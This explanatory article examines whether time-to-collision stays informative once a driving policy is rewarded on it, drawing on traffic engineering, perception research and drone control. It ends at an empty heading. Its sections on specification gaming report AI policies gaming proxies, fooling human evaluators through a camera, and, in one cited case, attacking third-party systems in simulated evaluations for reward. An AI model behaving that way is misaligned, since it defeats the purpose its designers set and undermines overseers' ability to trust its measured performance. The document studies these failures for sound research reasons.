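# Time-to-collision as a reward: whether a safety measure stays informative when the policy can influence it

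## Time-to-collision, reward terms and what it means to influence a measure

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time that would pass before two road users hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. Traffic engineers have used it since the 1970s to rate how dangerous an encounter was, because most dangerous encounters end without a crash and never appear in an accident report. Developers of automated driving now also include it in the score from which a program learns to drive, so that a short TTC lowers the score.

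An engineer who calculates TTC from footage of a junction does not affect how the drivers behave. A driving program in training changes TTC whenever it brakes, and the training procedure keeps whatever behaviour improves the measure. The improvement often comes from safer driving, but it can also come from driving that is as dangerous as before, or more so. Telling these cases apart requires terms from both traffic engineering and machine learning.

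### The measure and its assumptions

When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

A car 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 5 m/s has a TTC of 4 s. If its driver brakes until it is closing at 2 m/s and the gap is still roughly 20 m, TTC rises to about 10 s. Once the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap stops closing and TTC is infinite by convention. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) computes TTC this way.

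Time-to-collision (TTC) goes back to Hayward's *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972), which proposed grading near misses by the time left until collision. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, describes how Hayward plotted TTC over the course of an encounter. TTC falls to a minimum and then rises again after somebody brakes or swerves, and Hayward used that minimum to measure how close the encounter had come to a crash. Perception researchers study the same quantity as time-to-contact, which a viewer can perceive from the growth of an image.

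TTC is a forecast that assumes both parties keep a constant speed and heading and that their paths meet. If the paths do not meet, TTC cannot be computed, and *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports none for encounters without a collision course. The assumptions are roughly right for a few seconds on a straight road with steady traffic, but they are less reliable in towns. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, points out that turning, yielding and braking are common there and often break the assumptions, although TTC remains among the most widely used indicators of its kind.

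A short TTC is good evidence of danger, but a long one is much weaker evidence of safety, because TTC assumes that both cars keep their current speeds. Suppose two cars are travelling 5 m apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Their speeds match, so TTC is infinite, the best value it can have. Now the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower needs one second to react. By the end of that second, the gap has shrunk to 2 m, the closing speed is 6 m/s, and TTC is a third of a second.

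Another common measure, the time gap, covers this case. It is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed, here 5/30 or about 0.17 s, which is alarmingly short. But *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (Schick, 2023) notes that the time gap does not account for how the leading vehicle moves, so it has the same value whether that vehicle is pulling away or coming to a halt.

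Equal values of TTC can also require very different amounts of braking. A gap of 10 m closing at 5 m/s and a gap of 60 m closing at 30 m/s both give a TTC of 2 s. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, avoiding contact takes steady braking of at least 1.25 m/s² in the first case and 7.5 m/s², an emergency stop, in the second. According to Davis and colleagues, Swedish researchers ran into this problem when they moved on to rural intersections. They had counted an urban encounter as serious if TTC was below 1.5 s when evasive action began, but there they also had to take speed into account.

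### How a policy learns from reward

These programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical score. In the standard setup, described in Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, time is divided into steps, which for a car might be a tenth of a second each. At each step the program receives a description of the current situation and chooses an action, such as braking at a certain strength. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and faces a new situation. The policy is the rule that links situations to actions, and in current driving research it is usually a neural network.

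Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Its value decides how far ahead consequences matter. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ at 0.99, a penalty ten seconds away still carries about 37 per cent of its weight. With γ at 0.9 it carries about 0.003 per cent, and a crash ten seconds ahead has practically no influence on what the policy does now.

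The policy starts by acting more or less at random, normally in a simulator. The training algorithm then makes actions more likely when better returns follow them and less likely when worse returns do. Barto stresses that the reward evaluates only the action taken and does not show which other action would have been best. He also notes that actions affect the next situation as well as the next reward, so a policy can give up reward now to reach a situation where more is available. A driving policy can therefore partly influence which situations it will be scored in.

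The reward is a single number, but good driving has several aims, so designers usually add up several weighted components, called reward terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms used in driving research into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The weights determine how the aims are traded off against each other, and badly chosen weights have odd results. The review cites the case of a car behind a static obstacle. If the car loses one point for every second without progress and a hundred points for a crash, then waiting more than a hundred seconds brings a larger penalty than driving into the obstacle (ignoring discounting), and training will favour the crash.

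### Why designers add a safety measure

The obvious safety term is a penalty for each collision and nothing otherwise. It stays close to what the designer cares about, and many of the systems that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed use it. But it is sparse, meaning nearly every step of driving returns zero. A policy that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres scores the same as one that leaves two metres.

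Crashes are rare even among dangerous encounters. Using the Swedish threshold of 1.5 s, researchers estimated that human drivers have on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. An untrained policy in a simulator crashes far more often, but it crashes less as it improves, so a crash penalty provides the least information when the remaining faults are hardest to find. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) review around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and list sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges.

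A TTC term can penalise risky steps on which a collision penalty would be zero. In the form that Abouelazm and colleagues describe in their review, the penalty applies whenever TTC is below a chosen threshold and is zero above it. It can be constant or grow as TTC shrinks, for instance as 1/TTC. With 1/TTC and a threshold of 4 s, the penalty per step is 0.33 points at a TTC of 3 s, one point at 1 s and two points at 0.5 s. The policy therefore gets a graded signal throughout a dangerous approach, well before any impact, and also from near misses. The review recommends combining a sparse penalty for collisions with a dense one for risk. It also reports a preference for TTC over distance, because a small TTC marks a situation that needs an immediate response, while a small distance may not. This is a fair argument for penalising short TTC, but it does not establish that a policy with long TTC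 drives safely.

Reward shaping adds terms that guide learning before the final outcome arrives. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes such dense signals as often necessary for training to find a sparse objective on a practical budget. The risk is that a shaping term can change which policy scores best. One mathematical form of shaping avoids this, but designers don't usually write TTC penalties in that form.

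### Targets, proxies and gaming

The target is what the designer wants from the policy. For a driving policy, this means few and mild collisions at a useful speed. The target includes speed because a policy could otherwise avoid all collisions by never driving. A safety proxy is a measurable quantity, such as TTC, that stands in for the target during training.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many authors call this reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves that term for what happens during training. Neither term implies an intention to cheat. Training selects for score, and sometimes the highest-scoring behaviour is one the designer did not consider.

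The best-known example comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners, a boat race in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race, but the trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Points had been a reasonable guide to racing skill because people who played to win the race also collected targets, but once the policy was trained on points, a high score no longer indicated that it raced well.

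Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. It has several variants with different causes. The law describes a tendency, and many proxies remain useful after they become targets. Whether TTC does depends on how a policy changes it.

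### Five ways to change a reading

A policy can improve its TTC by reducing the danger, as the designer intended. For example, if a car closing on a slower one at 5 m/s brakes early and raises its TTC from 4 s to 10 s, a crash becomes both less likely and less severe.

A policy can also exploit a gap in the measure's definition. For the car that sits 5 m behind another at matching speed, TTC is infinite. The calculation is correct, but the definition leaves out the risk that the leader will brake. The threshold creates another gap, since a policy can hover just above 4 s indefinitely without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give a parallel from robotics. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block on the blue one.

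In other cases the policy moves into situations where the measure's forecast is wrong because its assumptions fail. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that measures built on constant motion may become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react strategically. For example, when two cars are on curved paths that will meet, a straight-line projection may show them missing each other until very late, so a TTC term barely penalizes the policy for choosing such a path. If a neural network estimates the danger, the situations where it is inaccurate are harder to predict, because they are the ones for which it had too little data.

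TTC can also improve because other drivers react to the car. A car that closes in on a slower driver may cause that driver to speed up or move over, and a car that edges into a junction may cause cross traffic to brake. Some influence of this kind is welcome, since an early turn signal also changes what others do and makes everyone safer. The important questions are whether the improvement depends on other drivers reacting in time, and what happens if one does not.

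A policy can also interfere with the measuring device. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues cite, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. A driving policy could similarly position the car so that a lorry hides a hazard from its sensors. Systems with access to computers can interfere more directly. *CheatBench* (2026) cites work from the same year in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked third-party systems, in simulated evaluations, to obtain higher rewards. A policy that controls only steering and pedals has far fewer options, but it can still change where the car's sensors are.

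The boundaries between these five are not always sharp, and one manoeuvre can involve several at once. Reducing the danger is the only one of the five that is always desirable.

After a policy is trained in this way, a better reading may no longer indicate less danger. Davis and colleagues cite a relation from traffic engineering that helps explain why. Ezra Hauer wrote in 1982 that the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts multiplied by the share of conflicts that end in a crash. Counting conflicts is therefore informative only as long as that share stays stable. Even among ordinary human drivers, conflicts can be weakly related to crashes, and some early studies found places where crashes appeared to fall as measures of conflict rose.

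Training on TTC affects both the number of low-TTC encounters and the share of them that end in a crash. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 low-TTC encounters and one in 100,000 ends in a crash, so the expected number of crashes is one. Training then halves the encounters to 50,000. If the share that end in a crash stays the same, expected crashes also halve. But if the remaining encounters are three times as likely to end in a crash, because the policy now follows so closely that there is no room to react, expected crashes rise to 1.5 even though there are half as many low-TTC encounters. A designer can't distinguish these outcomes from TTC alone, and has to count collisions separately.

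## How people and animals brake by time-to-contact

People and animals used time-to-collision to guide their movements long before engineers made it a reward term. Perception researchers call it time-to-contact and write it as the Greek letter tau. A driver changes tau by braking towards a stop line, and a pigeon changes it by slowing down for a perch. Psychologists and biologists have worked out what happens when an agent holds either tau or its rate of change at a chosen value. The outcome depends on which of the two the agent holds, at what value, and how hard it can brake.

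### Time from a growing image

An eye can obtain the ratio of distance to speed without measuring either. Suppose an object of width W lies at distance x and the viewer approaches it at speed v. As long as the object looks small, it covers an angle (in radians) of about

θ = W / x

As the distance shrinks, this angle grows at the rate

dθ/dt = W v / x²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

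θ / (dθ/dt) = x / v = tau

The ratio of an object's angular size to the rate at which that size grows does not depend on the object's width. A van 2 m wide and 40 m away covers 0.05 radians, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s its image grows by 0.0125 radians per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 4 s, the same as for a motorcycle at that distance and closing speed.

Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions* traces this relationship to *The Black Cloud*, a 1957 novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. A 1998 seminar note from York University also credits Hoyle with discovering it, and the Edinburgh psychologist David Lee with investigating and popularising it. In 1976 Lee based a theory of braking on it. He proposed that a driver could use tau to notice a collision course, decide when to start braking and control the braking, without estimating distance or speed.

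Cutting, Vishton and Braren (1995) point out in *How we avoid collisions* that research in Lee's tradition measures when a collision will occur, not whether it will. Like TTC, tau assumes constant speed, so it underestimates the time left to anyone already braking. Lee therefore used tau's rate of change, tau-dot, to explain the control of braking.

### What tau-dot measures

Let a be the deceleration that the brakes currently produce. Differentiating x/v with respect to time gives

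tau-dot = −1 + a x / v²

Without braking, tau-dot is −1, because each passing second takes one second off tau. Braking makes it less negative. The steady deceleration that stops a vehicle exactly at the obstacle is v²/(2x), and putting that in for a gives −0.5. Rearranging the equation shows why this value matters:

a / (v²/2x) = 2 (1 + tau-dot)

The left side is the current braking as a fraction of the braking required. At a tau-dot of −0.75 the driver is braking half as hard as required, and at −0.25 one and a half times as hard. A driver who can see tau-dot can therefore brake harder when it is below −0.5 and ease off when it is above, without knowing the distance, the speed or the size of the object. *Visual Control of Velocity of Approach by Pigeons When Landing* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 1993) sets out the full mathematics, with the opposite sign for tau-dot, and shows that a driver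 who brakes until tau-dot is above −0.5 and then keeps the brake steady will stop short of the obstacle.

An agent can also hold tau-dot itself constant, at some value −k. Tau then falls in a straight line from its starting value τ₀, so that after t seconds it is τ₀ − kt. Since speed is distance divided by tau, the distance obeys dx/dt = −x/(τ₀ − kt), and the solution is

x = x₀ (1 − kt/τ₀)^(1/k)

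Speed and braking follow by differentiating:

v = v₀ (1 − kt/τ₀)^(1/k − 1)

a = (1 − k) (v₀²/x₀) (1 − kt/τ₀)^(1/k − 2)

The bracket shrinks from one to zero over the approach, so the exponent in the last line determines how the required braking changes. When k is below 0.5, the exponent is positive, and braking starts hard and fades to zero. When k is 0.5, the exponent is zero and braking stays constant. When k is between 0.5 and 1, the exponent is negative and the required braking grows without limit.

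For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a stationary lorry, has a tau of 3 s. To stop at the lorry, it must decelerate at a steady 3.3 m/s².

| Distance left | k = 0.4 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20.0 m/s, braking at 4.0 m/s² | 20.0 m/s, braking at 3.3 m/s² | 20.0 m/s, braking at 1.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 13.2 m/s, braking at 3.5 m/s² | 14.1 m/s, braking at 3.3 m/s² | 17.4 m/s, braking at 2.0 m/s² |
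| 10 m | 6.8 m/s, braking at 2.8 m/s² | 8.2 m/s, braking at 3.3 m/s² | 14.0 m/s, braking at 3.9 m/s² |
| 3 m | 3.3 m/s, braking at 2.2 m/s² | 4.5 m/s, braking at 3.3 m/s² | 11.0 m/s, braking at 8.0 m/s² |

In theory, all three approaches end with the car at rest against the lorry, after 7.5, 6 and 3.75 seconds, but no brakes can follow the third to the end. If this car can brake at 8 m/s² at most, the driver can hold tau-dot steady only until 3 m from the lorry, where stopping in time would take 20 m/s². Full braking from there still leaves an impact at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). Lee and colleagues call such an approach a controlled collision.

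Tau alone would not have distinguished the safe approach from the crash. When tau reaches 1 s, the car must brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop if k is 0.5, but at 7.6 m/s² if k is 0.8.

### Tests with drivers

Lee's 1976 analysis of test drivers put their tau-dot at −0.425, slightly on the safe side of −0.5. In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren (1995) tested the theory with simulated approaches to an object, in which participants used a brake to control their deceleration. In some trials the object stood on a chequered ground, which gave cues to speed, distance and size. In others it had no background, so participants had only the growth of its image to go by. Mean tau-dot during braking was −0.51. Yilmaz and Warren also estimated, from the brake adjustments, the value around which participants were correcting, and obtained −0.44 and −0.52. Neither the ground nor the object's size had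 an overall effect.

The mean tau-dot is weak evidence by itself that drivers use tau-dot, because anyone who stops at an object under roughly steady braking will average about −0.5, even if they work out the required deceleration from speed and distance. The brake adjustments are stronger evidence, and so is the absence of a ground effect, since drivers who relied on speed and distance should have done worse without the chequered surface.

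In a later series of simulations, Rock and Harris (2006), in *Tau as a potential control variable for visually guided braking*, again found performance broadly compatible with Lee's strategy. But participants braked worse when the ground plane was missing, and they did no better in conditions that made tau easier to estimate. Rock and Harris concluded that tau-dot does not give a complete account of braking.

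The theory did even worse on a real road. In *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control* (December 2006), Rock, Greville-Harris and Yates had people drive instrumented cars and stop as close as possible to a visual target, from different speeds and times-to-contact. The data gave little support to tau-dot and fit better with a strategy in which drivers estimate the required deceleration directly and control their braking to match it.

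The required deceleration, v²/(2x), equals the speed divided by twice tau. A driver who can see tau and has a cue to speed, such as ground texture streaming past, therefore has the information this strategy needs. That would explain why the ground mattered to Rock and Harris's participants. It would also explain why a bare simulator display favours tau-dot most, since it removes the alternatives.

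*Measuring drivers' visual information needs during braking* shows that drivers need to keep watching as they brake. In this simulator study, people had to stop at marked positions, and in half of the trials the screen went blank when they began braking. In those trials, people who began braking six seconds or more from the target stopped too early and at variable positions. In a separate test, they underestimated distance by 70 per cent. Continuous visual feedback evidently corrects errors that would remain if drivers relied on a single calculation made at the start, but the result does not show which visual quantity they use.

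Tresilian (1991) made a broader critique of tau in a doctoral thesis on catching and hitting, *Perceptual Control of Interceptive Timing*. He examined the conditions under which tau can supply time-to-contact and identified several problems with it. His extension of the theory predicted that people would also use other variables. He tested this with glowing objects in the dark, which let him control exactly what his subjects could see. The results strongly suggested that people used the additional variables, and that some of these need not be visual. Tau is thus probably one of several sources of information that people use.

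### When to start braking

*Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) reviews two objections to the tau-dot strategy. The first is that it depends on producing a single value, −0.5, and offers no alternative if the driver cannot produce it. The second, from the psychologist Brett Fajen, is that it doesn't indicate when braking should begin, given how hard the driver can brake. Tau-dot is −1 during any approach at constant speed, even when it is already too late to stop. Fajen proposed that drivers instead compare the required deceleration with what their brakes can deliver, and keep it within that limit.

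Bingham favours another rule, proportional rate control, in which the driver holds the ratio of tau-dot to tau constant while braking. Before braking, tau-dot is −1, so the size of the ratio is 1/tau, which increases as the obstacle gets closer. The driver starts braking when the ratio reaches a chosen value. Followed exactly, this rule makes braking rise smoothly from zero to a peak of about 0.84 v₀/τ₀ and then fade. For a car that begins braking at 20 m/s with tau at 3 s, the peak is 5.6 m/s². At 30 m/s and the same tau, it is 8.4 m/s², slightly more than the brakes in the earlier example can provide. According to Bingham, a driver following the rule can recover from such shortfalls and can also switch to a less demanding ratio. The right moment to start still depends on the brakes, and Bingham proposes that people calibrate it to what their brakes can do.

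Kadihasanoglu, Beer and colleagues (2020), in *Control of visually guided braking using constant-τ and proportional rate*, found evidence for this rule in some braking but not all. Their participants used a joystick to stop as close as possible to simulated road signs. Those who braked continuously started at a certain proportional rate and tried to keep it constant. In impulsive braking, participants picked certain values of tau and braked so that tau did not fall below them, which closely resembles the behavior that a TTC penalty with a threshold encourages. Kadıhasanoğlu, Beer and Bingham (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics techniques used to model information and control*, had earlier used evolutionary methods with artificial agents to explore which optical variables and strategies could solve a similar braking task.

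Any such rule also has to work with delayed information, since nerves take time to carry signals. Bingham simulated fast reaches under two controllers. One used the relative distance between hand and target, and a delay of 30 milliseconds made it unstable. The other used a form of tau with proportional rate control, and it remained stable with delays of 100 milliseconds or more. The controllers differed in structure as well as in the information they used, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tau.

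### Landing on a perch or a flower

Unlike a driver approaching a lorry, a bird approaching a perch needs to make contact. If it brakes too hard, it stops short and drops, and if it brakes too little, its momentum tips it forward when its feet touch.

Lee and colleagues analysed film of 46 landings by pigeons that flew 3.3 m to a perch 2 cm thick. The birds flew normally, with one eye covered, or with tape around one eye that did not block its view. If a bird brakes at a constant rate, its speed should fall linearly over time, whereas if it holds tau-dot constant, tau should change linearly. Tau, measured from the position where the feet would land, fitted a straight line better (mean r² of 0.98 to 0.99) than speed did (0.84 to 0.89). Mean tau-dot was −0.775 in normal flight, −0.814 with tape around the eye and −0.792 with one eye covered.

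Those values are close to the k of 0.8 at which the car hit the lorry. They were appropriate for the pigeons, which the film shows still moving slowly forward as their feet met the perch. Lee and colleagues also report a hummingbird that held tau-dot at −0.71 while docking at a feeder, so that its bill entered the tube instead of stopping at the opening. Whether a given tau-dot is good or bad thus depends on the animal's goal and how much impact its body can absorb, neither of which is part of the measure.

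The pigeons also show how an agent's own movements can change a time-to-contact reading without changing the approach. A landing pigeon bobs its head about eight times a second, and during each bob the tau of the distance between eye and perch varies roughly twofold. A bird that steered by this tau would keep correcting for changes caused by its own head movements. Lee and colleagues show that bobbing does not affect the tau of the gap between the images of the feet and the perch, and suggest that the birds may use it.

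Honeybees appear to regulate tau more directly. The rate at which an image expands relative to its size is speed divided by distance, or 1/tau. Baird, Boeddeker and colleagues, in *A universal strategy for visually guided landing*, proposed in 2013 that bees land by keeping this expansion rate constant. If its value is c, then

v = c x, and therefore x = x₀ e^(−ct)

The bee's speed falls in proportion to its distance from the surface. At an expansion rate c of 3 per second, it flies at 90 cm/s when it is 30 cm away and at 9 cm/s when it is 3 cm away. The deceleration it needs, c²x at distance x, also shrinks towards zero. This is the limiting case in which k is zero and tau stays constant while the gap closes.

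To check that bees use expansion, the researchers placed a spinning spiral behind the landing point. A spinning spiral makes a surface appear to expand faster or slower than it really does, depending on the direction of spin. *Study shows bees use visual rate of expansion of ground* (2013) reports that the bees adjusted their speed to the false expansion and came in too slow or too fast. They were regulating the visual signal, so their landings suffered when the spiral broke the link between that signal and their true approach.

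The smooth constant rate in the earlier work came from averaging many flights. In 309 individual landings, Goyal, Baird and colleagues (2023), in *Visual guidance of honeybees approaching a vertical landing surface*, found that a bee typically holds one expansion rate for a while and then moves to another. Bees with a low rate tended to increase it, and those with a high rate tended to reduce it. Bumblebees also move between rates. Goyal, van Leeuwen and Muijres (2022), in *Bumblebees land rapidly by intermittently accelerating and decelerating toward the surface*, found in 10,005 landings that they mostly accelerate when they switch. An earlier model predicted that the stepwise method would be 16 per cent faster than a single constant rate, though 12 per cent slower than the birds' strategy. The animals evidently do not treat a steady expansion rate as an end in itself, since they repeatedly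 give it up and land sooner as a result.

### Why drones become unstable near the ground

When engineers copied the bees' method, their small drones descended smoothly at first, then started bouncing up and down near the surface. Rotor turbulence and blurred images can contribute, but de Croon (2015) showed in *Distance estimation with efference copies and optical flow maneuvers* that the bouncing occurs even without them.

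The simplest controller compares the measured expansion rate with the desired one and changes the thrust in proportion to the error, using a fixed factor called the gain. But the same change in thrust has a larger effect on the measured rate near the ground. Changing the vertical speed by 0.1 m/s alters the ratio of speed to height by 0.01 per second at a height of 10 m, and by 0.1 per second at 1 m. A gain that gives good control high up therefore makes the controller overcorrect near the ground.

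The height at which this becomes critical follows from the time between corrections. Suppose the controller updates every T seconds with gain K, and the expansion rate is wrong by an amount e. The controller responds with an acceleration of Ke. By the next update this has changed the speed by KeT and the expansion rate by roughly KeT/z, where z is the height. If KT/z equals 1, the correction removes the error. If it equals 2, the error comes back at full size with the opposite sign, and beyond that each correction makes it larger. Control thus becomes unstable at a height of

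z = K T / 2

De Croon derives this result formally. With a gain of 20 and an update every 0.03 s, the critical height is 0.3 m. His simulated drone used these settings but also had a delay of 0.15 s, and it began to oscillate at about 0.7 m.

A drone that measures only the expansion rate can't determine its height, since a fast descent from far up and a slow one close to the ground can produce the same rate. De Croon realized that the oscillation can indicate height because, for a given gain, it begins at a predictable height. A drone that detects it can then start its final landing procedure. The drone can detect the oscillation easily because the relation between thrust and motion changes. In a smooth descent, the drone increases thrust when it sinks too fast. Once it oscillates, its corrections arrive so late that thrust is falling when it should be rising.

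The method also works in hover. The drone tries to keep the expansion rate at zero and slowly raises its gain until small oscillations appear. The gain at that point is roughly proportional to height. In tests with a Parrot AR drone, a straight-line fit between gain and height gave a median error of 0.28 m. *Monocular distance estimation from optic flow during active landing maneuvers* (2014) had already proposed a way to estimate distance during landing, which de Croon describes as using the thrust needed to hold a constant expansion rate. Wind distorts that estimate. De Croon calculates that with a downward wind of 1 m/s, the thrust at ground level equals the thrust at about 4.5 m in still air. Oscillation depends much less on wind because it reflects how strongly the measure responds to the drone's own actions.

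Other designs adjust the gain during the descent, as in *Adaptive Control Strategy for Constant Optical Flow Divergence Landing* (2016). In *Bioinspired adaptive visual servoing control for quadrotors*, Hazelaar, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined a falling gain with the stepwise strategy of bees to fly a drone through the front opening of a box 60 cm across. From far away the box covered few pixels, so small errors in counting them badly distorted the measured expansion rate. At close range the drone lost sight of the visual cues, so it completed the landing with a preprogrammed one-second manoeuvre.

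### What holding the measure guarantees

Keeping tau-dot at or above −0.5 until the vehicle stops guarantees that it does not hit the obstacle at speed, because it is braking at least as hard as necessary at every moment. This holds for any speed, distance and object size, provided that the tau-dot reading is accurate, the obstacle does not start moving towards the vehicle, and the brakes can deliver the deceleration. Tau-dot does not indicate whether the brakes can do so.

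A driver needs to know the maximum deceleration as well as tau to work out the latest moment to brake. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration A can still stop if tau is at least v/(2A). At 8 m/s², this is 1.25 s for a car travelling at 20 m/s and 2.5 s at 40 m/s. Both times double on a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s². A fixed threshold of 1.5 s is enough up to 24 m/s on the first surface, but only up to 12 m/s on the second. An agent that regulates tau therefore also has to know its speed and braking limit, and designers of adaptive cruise control face the same requirement.

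An animal also needs some sense of how good its information is. Lee and colleagues found that pigeons with tape around an eye, or with one eye covered, approached more slowly, braked more gently and extended their feet earlier. They held tau-dot at nearly the same value as before, so they showed their extra caution by approaching more slowly.

Animals and human drivers also experience the outcome of their braking. A pigeon that lands too hard can injure itself even if it held tau-dot steady, and this presumably helps keep the value it uses suited to its body. A driving policy gets no such correction unless its designer includes collisions in the reward.

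## A car-following policy rewarded for time-to-collision

Car following is the simplest driving task in which a policy can learn from TTC, because there is one lane, one vehicle ahead, and the policy controls only its own car's speed. In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained such a policy with a reward based partly on TTC, and it produced far fewer short TTCs than the human drivers in the same traffic. How much safer the policy became depends on how closely TTC is related to crashes and on which kinds of dangerous driving leave TTC long.

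### Short TTCs and crash records

Hayward's near misses are useful to an engineer only if the places with many of them also have many crashes. Early support for this came from studies described in *Traffic Conflicts*, in which observers at rural and urban intersections recorded situations that forced a road user to take evasive action. These conflicts correlated well with long-term accident data. But the observers judged whether someone had to take evasive action and did not measure TTC, so the result supports TTC only indirectly.

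Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022), in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, extended TTC to cover sideways as well as forward movement and applied it to data from 98 instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. For each of 75 highway segments, they calculated the share of lane-change readings with TTC below a threshold and compared it with the segment's crash rate, using records of 1,025 rear-end and 336 sideswipe crashes. The correlation was 0.36 for rear-end crashes, 0.51 for sideswipes and 0.46 for both together.

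These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are moderate. Short TTCs account for 13 per cent of the variation between segments in rear-end crashes and 26 per cent in sideswipes (the squares of the correlations). Guo and colleagues also tried many thresholds and reported the ones with the highest correlation (3.3 s for rear-end crashes and 5 s for sideswipes), which makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it is. However, their readings came only from lane changes, and TTC might predict rear-end crashes better in ordinary car following.

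Crash records accumulate slowly, especially for rare types of crash. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason simulation is becoming a popular way to test safety measures. In the paper's 30 simulated encounters between a car and an articulated lorry, an existing two-dimensional TTC formula identified 7 of 15 sideswipe collisions, and the revised formulas identified 14. This kind of test can show whether a measure warns of a particular collision, but not whether a driver with fewer short TTCs has fewer crashes.

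The crash records in Ann Arbor and at the intersections come from human drivers, and an automated vehicle could change the relation between TTC and crashes in either direction. Suppose a car is 20 m from a stationary obstacle and approaching at 10 m/s, so TTC is 2 s. A person who needs one second to react has 10 m left and must brake at 5 m/s². A controller that reacts in a tenth of a second has 19 m left and needs only 2.6 m/s², so the same TTC is less dangerous for the controller. But a controller can also match another car's speed so exactly that TTC stays long even when it follows more closely than most people would dare.

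de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, discuss a statistical method that faces the same problem. It fits a distribution to the most extreme values of a measure such as TTC and extrapolates from them to the probability of a crash. Researchers have used it successfully to predict crash frequencies, but the estimate does not allow for changes in how the driver behaves. Replacing a person with a trained policy is a large change of that kind. A relation between TTC and crashes that holds for people therefore needs fresh evidence for each policy, and most of all for a policy that has learned to improve its TTC.

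### The recorded traffic and the reward

Zhu and colleagues took their traffic data from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme of the US Department of Transportation. Its cameras recorded every vehicle on about 500 m of the I-80 freeway in Emeryville, California, for 45 minutes of a congested afternoon in April 2005. From these data they extracted 1,341 car-following events, each lasting more than 15 s, in which one vehicle stayed behind another in the same lane. They used 938 events for training and the rest for testing.

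In the simulation, the leader repeats its recorded motion (log replay). The follower starts with its recorded gap and speed, and the policy drives it from there. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives the follower's speed, the gap and the difference in speed, and chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s², which takes effect at once. The policy is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 30 units.

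The reward at each step adds three terms with equal weight:

r = F_TTC + F_headway − F_jerk

The TTC term is

F_TTC = log(TTC/7) if TTC is between 0 and 7 s, and 0 otherwise

With natural logarithms, the TTC term of the reward is −0.34 at a TTC of 5 s, −1.25 at 2 s and −1.95 at 1 s, and it falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. The reward has no separate penalty for a collision. Published thresholds for a dangerous TTC ranged from 1.5 to 5 s, so Zhu and colleagues derived theirs from the recordings of human driving, choosing 7 s because 10 per cent of the TTC values were below it.

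The second term uses time headway, the time between the leader and the follower passing the same point. This is almost the same as the time gap, except that it can also include the length of the leading vehicle. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, a curve with a single peak and a long tail towards high values, to the headways of the human drivers. The height of the curve at a headway of h seconds is the reward:

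F_headway = exp(−(ln h − 0.4226)² / (2 × 0.4365²)) / (h × 0.4365 × √(2π))

The reward is therefore higher for headways that were more common among human drivers. It peaks at 0.66 for a headway of 1.26 s and falls to 0.38 at 2 s and 0.07 at 0.5 s. The reward does not follow official advice on safe distances. Zhu and colleagues note that Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, yet their formula gives slightly more for 0.9 s (0.49) than for 1.8 s (0.47).

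The third term, F_jerk, concerns comfort. It is the square of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, divided by 3,600. The divisor is the square of the largest possible jerk, 60 m/s³, which occurs when the policy switches from full braking to full acceleration in one step. A jerk of 5 m/s³ lowers the reward by only 0.007 points, so this term matters much less than the others in normal driving.

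### Results measured with the rewarded quantity

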